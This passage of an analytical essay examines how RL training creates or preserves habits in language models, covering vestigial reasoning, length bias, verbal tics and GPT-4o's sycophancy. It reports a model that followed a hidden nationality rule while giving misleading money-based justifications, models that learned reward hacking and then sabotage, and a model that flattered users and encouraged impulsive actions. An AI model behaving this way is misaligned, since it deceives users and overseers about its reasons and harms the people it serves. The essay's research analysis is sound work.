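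The best run can differ greatly from the typical one. When the later version trained on the earlier version's answers, one run rose by 66.5 points to 80%. That run accounts for about 4.2 points of the average gain of 4.5, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run also requires checking answers against the correct ones, which reintroduces the information that the random reward was supposed to exclude. Mao and colleagues define the property they want to measure as the highest expected performance, so the averages suit their purpose better than the maxima.

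An average gain doesn't require a bias in the algorithm either. Accuracy starts at 13.5%, so it has far more room to rise than to fall. Suppose random updates change the logit for a correct answer by +2 in one run and −2 in another. Accuracy would end at about 54% in the first run and 2% in the second. The average would be 28%, about double the starting accuracy, even though the average change in the logit is zero.

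Mao and colleagues also took a version with an accuracy of 20.5% and trained it on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction presumably led the model to write something like a mathematical solution, and random rewards could then strengthen whatever habits those solutions contained. The changes carried over to real questions because the model uses the same weights for both.

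### Bias or drift in a neutral habit

Random drift could produce a rise in code reasoning like the one Shao and colleagues saw, but it would take some luck. A habit that appears 65% of the time has more room to fall than to rise. If its logit moves by +2 in one run and −2 in another, its frequency ends at about 93% and 20%, which average 57%. Drift should therefore lower the habit's frequency slightly on average over many seeds.

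Shao and colleagues also gave the reward with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 instead of 0.5, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at all four settings. If rises and falls were equally likely, all four would rise one time in 16. This is weak evidence for a systematic push over chance, and the clipped runs that declined in Chen and colleagues' experiments count against it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require running many seeds with several updates per batch and the same number with one, then measuring how often the habit appears in each run.

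The bandit and the entropy measurements are stronger evidence for a bias towards behaviour that is already common. This bias should also affect neutral habits in ordinary training, since their advantages are just as random. Its size depends on how many updates the software makes with each batch and how far the policy moves between them. REINFORCE or RLOO with a single update per batch shouldn't have this bias, so neutral habits should change only through drift.

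Clipping favours the more common option, so it wouldn't remove a habit that has become nearly universal. Chen and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty. RLHF usually has one, which would counteract some of this bias, although none of these experiments measured how much.

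## Experiments on useless text that training leaves behind

Early in training, a policy may need to work through a problem in writing. Later, it may be able to answer directly but still write out the work. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that much of the reasoning trained models write is left over in this way. He thinks reasoning patterns persist because they were once correlated with high reward and nothing in particular about training removes them. He had previously expected training to make every token of the reasoning useful, but changed his mind partly because of an experiment with loan applications.

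### Loan decisions with a hidden rule

In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject loans. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write its reasoning before its decision. The experimenters chose a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, and gave a reward of 2 points for a decision that followed it. A valid answer and correct formatting earned up to half a point each.

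The model learned the nationality rule within about 150 steps and then followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually while restating the application. It never gave nationality as a reason and argued about money instead. When one applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090, the model dismissed the shortfall if the applicant was listed as "Canadian" and treated it as a serious risk if the applicant was listed as "American".

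*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this kind of after-the-fact justification to rewarding correct answers whether or not they depend on the reasoning.

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would no longer need its reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing responses to start with the decision.

| What the model writes | Decisions that follow the rule |
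|---|---|
| Reasoning, then the decision | 99.5% |
| The decision only, though the prompt still asks for reasoning | 73.6% |
| The decision only, with a prompt that asks for nothing else | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But about half the applicants are Canadian, so a model that approved everyone would score about 50%. The model kept only 48% to 63% of its advantage over that baseline when it couldn't reason first. The unfamiliar format may explain some of the loss, but the figures don't show how much.

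Another of Arditi's tests is harder to reconcile with the vestigial account. The experimenters took 1,200 responses whose reasoning never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. A model that ignored its reasoning would have reversed nearly all of them. In normal use, the decision mostly follows the slanted argument about money, even though the model can often reach the same decision without that argument.

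In a follow-up, the model could add to the old reasoning before deciding, and 75% of the decisions stayed the same. When the experimenters kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, about 37% stayed the same. So no single early phrase seems to determine the decision. One commenter argued that the model relies on its reasoning only because the reasoning happens to be reliable, and that longer or noisier training would teach it to read the nationality directly from the application. These runs lasted at most 300 steps, so they can't show whether that is true.

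### Text that helped early and text that never helped

Biddulph writes that training may reinforce reasoning that correlates with right answers without causing them. The covariance result narrows this claim. Apart from credit that spills over through shared weights, training reinforces a phrase on average only if writing it makes a right decision on that application more likely.

The results for Arditi's other rules fit the narrower version. The model already tended to discuss income, which led it to the right decision when the rule was to approve applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, and to the wrong one when the rule was reversed. Across the rules tested, citing an attribute tended to become more common with training if it had accompanied right decisions beforehand, and less common if it had accompanied wrong ones. The changes were modest, but this pattern is what one would expect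 if the text influenced the decisions.

A remark about income is "vestigial" if it improves the decisions early in training but later makes no difference, because the policy has learned to decide just as well without it. A phrase that never affected the decision, such as a restatement of the applicant's age, never received systematic credit. If it remains at the end of training, it most likely came from the starting model.

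Several details of the loan runs made the model more likely to keep the text. The starting model already wrote this kind of reasoning, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 discouraged departures from the starting model's behaviour. The formatting reward required a reasoning section, though not a long one. The reasoning took about 300 tokens and responses could be up to 512, so the limit put little pressure on length.

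The reward signal also nearly disappeared. If 99.5% of sampled decisions are right, 96% of groups of eight contain only right decisions, and these groups give GRPO no information about which reasoning was better. Biddulph says the mix of reasoning patterns is "ossified forever" once training converges. The lack of reward differences would explain why the mix changes so slowly, but "forever" is too strong, because the remaining groups still produce noise and the mix could drift without a KL penalty.

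### Penalizing length

A commenter on Biddulph's essay said that a length penalty would remove most useless text, at least on prompts like those in training, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. Theory supports this, because when every token is penalized, useless text lowers the reward and training pushes against it.

A length penalty also removes text that helps a little. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.002. A useless 50-token remark lowers the reward by 0.1, so training makes it less common. Training also makes a 50-token arithmetic check less common if the check raises the success rate by only eight percentage points, which adds just 0.08 to the expected reward.

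Experiments with token budgets used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A right answer earned a reward of 1, minus 0.002 for each token the response was over or under its budget. After training on 8,000 mathematics problems, the model wrote about 270 tokens when the budget was 10 and solved 86.5% of the problems, compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500. In a longer run with shrinking budgets, responses shortened to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. A budget can also reward padding. When the budget was 500, the model sometimes made up a second problem and solved that too.

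Biddulph advises against length penalties despite expecting them to work, because they give a model a reason to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The budget experiments found no such encoding, and with very small budgets the models mostly guessed.

### When training discards the reasoning

Biddulph points out in a footnote that a policy that learned to write only what it needed would write nothing before a loan decision, and that nobody seems to expect this. In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) report something close to that outcome.

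The experiments compared a strict reward, which required the model to think first and then answer, with a flexible one that accepted either alternating thinking and answering or an answer alone. With the flexible reward, the policy ended up answering directly in every run, across models from five families and three training algorithms. The table gives the reported accuracy figures, averaged here over six models.

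| Test | Strict format | Flexible format |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| rStar-Coder (programming) | 68.6% | 65.8% |
| ReClor (logic) | 77.8% | 73.1% |
| Planning-Mystery (planning) | 73.3% | 70.3% |

The flexible format did worse in 21 of the 24 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. The discarded reasoning was therefore useful, so its disappearance isn't an example of training removing useless text.

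Sanyal and colleagues attribute the result to a built-in preference for whatever is easiest to learn, but the ordinary gradient may be enough to explain it. Suppose that early in training the policy formats 95% of direct answers correctly but only 60% of answers with a thinking section, and that thinking raises accuracy by four points. If format and accuracy count equally, thinking lowers the average format reward by 0.35 and raises the average accuracy reward by only 0.04. Training then makes thinking rarer, which gives the policy fewer chances to learn the longer format. It may never reach the point where it uses the tags reliably and thinking increases the total reward.

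The paper's experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim that the collapse persists even when the thinking format earns up to four times the reward. The experiment rewarded three nested formats: a boxed answer, a boxed answer inside answer tags, and the full format with thinking, which earned four times as much as the simplest one. The policy made little progress on the full format for 150 to 200 steps, then learned it together with the middle one, so the larger reward did eventually teach it to write a thinking section.

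In another experiment, the formats were mutually exclusive and each earned the same reward when produced correctly. Every run settled on the simplest format, while the rewards for the others stayed at their starting values. This suggests that the policy almost never produced the others correctly, so attempting them earned less reward on average.

The KL penalty mattered here too. The policy moved to short direct answers with a coefficient of 0.1 but not with 0.3. This fits the loan runs, which also used a penalty and where the starting model's reasoning stayed.

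Training can also remove a model's reasoning but leave useless text in its place. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a clear example in a model that reads several candidate solutions and gives a final answer. During training, its responses quickly got shorter, until it often just copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions into the thinking section. A version trained to answer without thinking was only slightly less accurate.

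Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, trained several models on programming, mathematics and common-sense questions with a right-or-wrong reward. The models' reasoning grew longer as accuracy improved, then shrank while accuracy levelled off. The trained models also kept their performance with reasoning turned off. This is what we would expect if written reasoning helps at first and then becomes redundant.

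But redundancy alone wouldn't shorten the text. GRPO's division by length may have done so, because it favours shorter correct answers and most answers are correct late in training. Singh and colleagues used PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE but combined the results across models and tasks, so the cause can't be identified from their curves. They also found that accuracy on tasks they hadn't trained on fell as the reasoning shrank. Text that is redundant on the training task may still help on other tasks, or the same training may have caused both declines.

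### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Models that reason at length often keep going after they have reached an answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted words such as "wait" and "but" in 6,023 responses and found an average of 106 per response, of which 37% were "wait". It concludes that such words aren't necessary for effective reasoning and that leaving them out often makes reasoning more efficient.

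*VERS* (2026) measured what the later reasoning contributes. The experimenters asked the model for its current answer at the end of each paragraph and counted the answer as settled once four in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. They then compared three ways of finishing on 387 questions.

| After the answer settles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% |
| Stop thinking and write out an answer | 49.4% |
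| Carry on thinking as usual | about 53% |

Most of the gap between the settled answer and the full response closes when the model writes out its answer. The rest of the thinking adds 3.9 points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3) overall and 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. A habit of checking can help on average because the policy can't identify in advance which answers need correcting. On most questions, though, the extra text may change nothing, and a reader looking at one response would probably call most of it useless.

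Text can also help without making sense. *Beyond Semantics* describes transformers trained to solve problems using step-by-step traces from a search algorithm. Training on traces deliberately mismatched with their problems worked about as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes better on unfamiliar tasks. This was supervised training, so it doesn't show what training on a reward would preserve. But a habit of writing irrelevant text isn't necessarily useless, since the extra tokens may help the network compute.

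### Nonsense words in reasoning

Some reasoning models write text that no reader can follow. OpenAI's o3, for example, has produced strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes. For example, the text might be a more efficient private language, filler that helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought, or a "spandrel", an accidental by-product of successful reasoning. If a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning and its answer is right, the update reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning.

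The spandrel account is correct for a single update but leaves out the other rollouts. A stumble that comes after the decisive reasoning and changes nothing gets no credit on average across rollouts, like the tic that follows the right choice. For spandrels to spread widely, there must be another cause, such as luck, shared weights or the bias from clipping.

In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph later explained o3's odd words as drift, comparing them to the gradual changes in a language that nothing keeps stable. He doubts that o3 learned them because they were efficient, since it often repeats the same word several times in a row.

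Experiments suggest that drift alone doesn't explain the useless text, at least in small models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with unusually random sampling and a bonus for unpredictable text began to write nonsense words, while its accuracy held steady or improved. Several of the same words appeared in runs with different random seeds. Pure drift should have produced different words each time, so the training setup or the starting model must have made these words more likely. The reasoning between the nonsense words stayed readable, and the model seemed to ignore the nonsense.

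Meta's report on its coding model CWM, quoted in a comment under 1a3orn's post, gives a rare description of how such a habit changes during training. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes less common early in training. It can increase again later, when some successful responses containing gibberish get reinforced, especially on long software-engineering tasks. Groups with only one successful response, which are common on hard tasks, may cause this increase.

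DeepSeek's R1 had a milder problem, which was that it mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, and this slightly reduced the model's performance. Either the mixing helped a little, or the extra reward made training favour correctness less.

### Removing the illegible parts

A researcher who posts as Jozdien tested whether illegible text matters in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. Jozdien cut off each response's reasoning at the first illegible passage and made the model answer from what remained. Wrong answers increased by 36%.

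However, the cut removed all the reasoning after that point, including any legible parts. As the *VERS* test showed, stopping a model's thinking early can lower its accuracy even after its answer has apparently settled. So the 36% is good evidence that the rest of the reasoning mattered, but much weaker evidence that the illegible words did. Jozdien also sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness.

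Some of the illegibility may not have come from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist repeated Jozdien's experiment on R1 using the same code but a different company to host the model. A judge model scored R1's reasoning on difficult science questions, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Incorrect |
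|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 28.8% |

None of the new responses scored above 5, while about a fifth of the original ones scored 7 or more. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The trained weights were supposed to be the same both times, so the most likely explanation is a faulty setup at the first company. Jozdien accepted that this had contaminated the R1 results and thought, though not confidently, that the Qwen results were less sensitive to the choice of company.

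Before attributing strange text to training, anyone looking for side effects of credit assignment should check that the text also appears when the same model runs on different software.

### Correction limited to trained contexts

The useless text discussed so far does little or no harm. A stronger test is to teach a model behaviour that people dislike and then train against it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

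The researchers then applied RLHF using ordinary chat-style prompts, after which the model behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out work. More varied RLHF prompts were an effective remedy.

This looks like the theoretical case of a habit in contexts that training never samples, since the chat prompts gave the policy no opportunity for sabotage. It also shows that shared weights can spread a bad habit to new contexts without spreading the correction as far. In an evaluation that used only chat prompts, the habit would have seemed to be gone.

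## Human preferences and the habits of deployed models

Answers usually get longer during RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the increase to the reward model, which scored longer answers higher, so perfect credit assignment wouldn't have prevented it. Researchers had noticed the increase early but mostly dismissed it as an artefact of PPO.

### Length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on human comparisons of answers to web questions, technical answers ranked by their upvotes on Stack Exchange, and dialogues with machine-generated preferences. To separate length from other qualities, they grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared each group's average score before and after training. A gain within a group must come mostly from something other than length.

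| Preference data | Tokens per answer before | Tokens per answer after | Gain in reward | Share of the gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| Dialogue | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

On web questions, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers, and 2% came from other changes. The 2% is a rough figure because few answers after training were as short as the ones before, which left little to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share from other changes was 15%. The technical answers had less room to grow because they started close to the length limit.

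In the preference data, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models strongly favoured length, with correlations between score and length of 0.55 to 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the web question data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The reward model had apparently learned little about those answers besides their length. Balancing didn't help with the dialogues, where the correlation stayed at 0.62. Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation on web questions without reducing accuracy, so an accurate reward model doesn't have to be this biased.

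They also tried to limit length during PPO. Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average web answer from 230 tokens to 120 but barely affected the other two tasks. A length penalty shortened the dialogues from 94 tokens to 72 but stopped the reward from improving on the other tasks. In every run where the reward improved, the answers were still longer than before training, roughly as theory predicts for a habit that the reward model scores highly.

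One experiment used no reward model and rewarded the policy only for producing answers close to a target length. On web questions, a panel of language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On dialogue, the figures were 64% for the length-only reward and 63% for ordinary PPO. The judges weren't simply picking longer answers, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on web questions, even though it averaged 141 tokens against 118 for the trained policy's answers.

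So a reward that measured only length seems to have changed other features of the text too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates on these two tasks were not reliably above 50%. But the longest of eight answers may often be unusually rambling, which would make it a poor comparison.

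### Eloquence and a positive tone

Reward models also give higher scores for style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model before and after training on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score, holding the prompt and the other features fixed.

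After training, an eloquent answer scored 0.81 points higher than a plain one. The standard formula for predicting preferences gives the eloquent answer a 69% chance of winning an otherwise even comparison. In the earlier version the gap was 1.40 points, so the human comparisons weakened an existing bias. They also raised the value of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended.

The regression depends on another model's labels, and it can't separate the effect of eloquence from that of good qualities that nobody labelled. In a more direct test, Revel and colleagues rewrote answers in a more positive tone, and the reward model's scores then often disagreed more with the human choices.

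In 26% of pairs, the reward model scored the answer people had rejected higher than the one they had chosen. Some of these disagreements probably come from careless or ambiguous human choices. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched their choice both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it failed to match both times.

### A dialect bias that training left in place

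Preference training can also leave a habit unchanged because the reward gives little signal about it. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) looked for biases against speakers of African American English in Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained the model with RLOO, and separately with DPO and ORPO, which learn from comparisons without a reward model.

The test puts African American English and Standard American English versions of a tweet into a prompt that ends with "He is", and compares the probabilities of various personality traits as the next words. Before training, the model linked both the most flattering and the most unflattering traits to African American English, and neutral ones to Standard American English. That pattern remained after all three methods. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more.

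Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the dialect associations harder to change. In one test, the average change under DPO was 0.175 without prior fine-tuning and 0.053 with it. Preference data translated into African American English shifted some associations, but the overall pattern remained.

The bias came from pretraining, so credit assignment during RLHF didn't create it, but its persistence contradicts the idea that RLHF routinely removes unwanted habits. Models rarely have to complete a sentence about a stranger's character during chat training, so the rollouts probably contained almost nothing for the reward to correct. RLOO ran for only one pass through the data, and longer training might have had more effect, although three passes with DPO didn't change the result much.

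### A small preference in a judge's scores

A policy can also pick up a habit from a part of the reward too small to notice. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model with a stated preference, such as for elephants or tigers, scores the policy's outputs, and the policy can acquire that preference from the scores.

The experimenters split the reward into a part that two judges with different preferences shared and a part on which they differed. The policy learned the required format from the shared part, which accounted for most of the change in its behaviour. The difference between the judges made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the transfer in both settings they tested. Because the rest of the reward stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the difference caused the transfer.

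Replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the answers was enough to transfer the preference to the policy. This fits how GRPO magnifies small gaps between otherwise equal answers. But the transfer was fragile. In one case the policy moved away from the judge's preference, but only with one of three wordings of the sentence that gave the judge its persona. So even a developer who knows that a reward model has a slight preference can't easily predict what the policy will learn.

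### Goblins in ChatGPT

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the text needs at that point. It recommends checking a suspect word, such as "delve", against writing of the same kind before calling it overused. The best-documented tic in a deployed model is the word "goblin", whose history OpenAI reconstructed from its own training records.

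According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was too familiar. Staff investigated its verbal tics and included the word "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen it a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but OpenAI investigated again after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

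The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, added instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions to be playful explain some of the difference, but not why the word became more common from one model to the next.

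OpenAI's staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher average scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets, though this percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The smallest audit that could produce this percentage has 21 datasets, with the reward favouring creature words in 16. If the reward had no bias and the datasets were independent, it would favour creature words in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time.

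### Whether the word earned its credit

The audit suggests that the reward favoured creature words such as "goblin" themselves. This is a simpler explanation than uniform credit, under which the words would be reinforced only because they appeared in answers that scored well for other reasons. OpenAI's account sounds more like uniform credit, since it begins with training that rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain the words.

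The audit doesn't settle which of these happened, because it compared whole answers, and answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. If writing "goblin" made an answer more playful than the policy's likely alternative would have, the word caused part of the reward and was credited correctly. If the likely alternative was an equally playful word, "goblin" became more common for some other reason, such as chance or shared weights. OpenAI could test this by replacing the creature's name with another word in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions, but it doesn't report having done so.

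The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet the habit also spread to answers without them. OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Suppose "goblin" started in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of the others, and both rates tripled. Most of the additional uses would be in Nerdy answers, but tripling the probability of a rare word takes about the same increase in its logit whatever the starting rate. This suggests that training raised the word's logit about as much without the instructions as with them, so the effect of the weight changes hardly depended on the personality.

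That would be a large spillover between contexts through shared weights, and OpenAI concludes that the habit did transfer from the Nerdy training. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report a run that left out only the Nerdy reward, so another reward in the same training could have raised the rate in ordinary answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* included a control of this kind.

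### Recycled answers

Developers also use models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI thinks this kept the tic going. Training makes the tic more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts become fine-tuning data, and a model trained on them is more likely to produce the tic.

A made-up example shows how fast this could work. Suppose developers fine-tune a model's successor on the best quarter of the model's answers. If 2% of the answers contain "goblin" and 40% of those are selected, then 3.2% of the selected answers contain the word. If the successor uses the word at that rate and the developers select the same way, the share rises to 5.1% in the next round.

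If the selection ignored goblins, the rate would stay near 2%. Fine-tuning teaches the new model to write like its examples, including in ways that never affected a score, so a neutral habit can outlast the model it arose in. The fine-tuned model is also typically the reference for the KL penalty in the next round of RLHF, and the penalty then helps preserve the habit.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics as well. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

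### The drop, the second rise and the remedies

Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement, since users could no longer select the instructions that drew out most of the goblins. The drop therefore doesn't show that training had removed the habit from the weights.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is OpenAI's clearest evidence that the habit no longer needed the personality's instructions. It doesn't show whether the recycled data alone was enough to sustain it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward may have contributed again.

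OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered such words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

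The prompt instruction suppresses the words without changing the weights. Removing the reward stops the reinforcement but doesn't by itself remove the habit. Filtering the data should help most with future models, since they would no longer learn the words from their predecessors' answers, though it could miss a creature nobody thought to list. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published measurement of how often later models mention goblins, so it isn't clear how well any of these remedies worked.

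### Outside evidence on the goblins

Both OpenAI and Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, reported the rise. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena as saying that a plot of its own traffic confirmed the pattern in successive GPT models. Arena's prompts had no instruction against creatures, so the traffic reflected what GPT-5.5 wrote without one.

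The blogger's own tests found almost no sign of a preference for goblins. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature starting with "G", and it never mentioned goblins in ten conversations about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 showed the strongest preference, answering "goblin" eight times out of ten when asked for its favourite word of the form "g___n". The blogger took the results as evidence against an effect of RLHF.

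Ten samples are too few to rule out such a habit. If a model mentions goblins in 5% of its answers, ten answers have a 60% chance of containing none. A one-word question also leaves no room for metaphors, where OpenAI says the goblins appeared.

The habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found goblins and gremlins mentioned regularly in personal chats from late March 2025. One person's chats are weak evidence, but OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before November.

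### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

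In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained in a longer statement that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI also thought that user feedback probably made the shift larger, because it can favour agreeable answers.

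Changing the weights on different rewards can reverse whether training encourages or discourages a habit, even if each reward still scores the habit the same way. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower on the primary reward and 0.3 points higher on user feedback. When only the primary reward counts, training makes flattery rarer. If each reward has half the weight, flattery raises the combined score by 0.05 and training makes it more common. A developer who compares the average combined score before and after the update would see an improvement.

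OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a related reason. A trial with a small number of users gave good results on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But people who reward agreeable answers in training data will also reward them in a trial, so the trial had the same bias it needed to detect. The automated tests looked good too, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

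The rollback replaced the weights with an older set, so it doesn't show whether further training would have removed the flattery. The incident also doesn't test uniform credit, because if OpenAI's account is right, the combined reward favoured flattering answers and training reinforced them. OpenAI based this account on its own investigation, which it described as early, and its statements don't report runs that made the changes one at a time and compared how much each increased flattery.

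Public cases like these also overrepresent habits that last, because developers investigate what users notice and complain about in released models. If a phrase became common for a few hundred training updates and then faded before release, nobody outside the company would have seen it, and the developer would have had little reason to investigate it.
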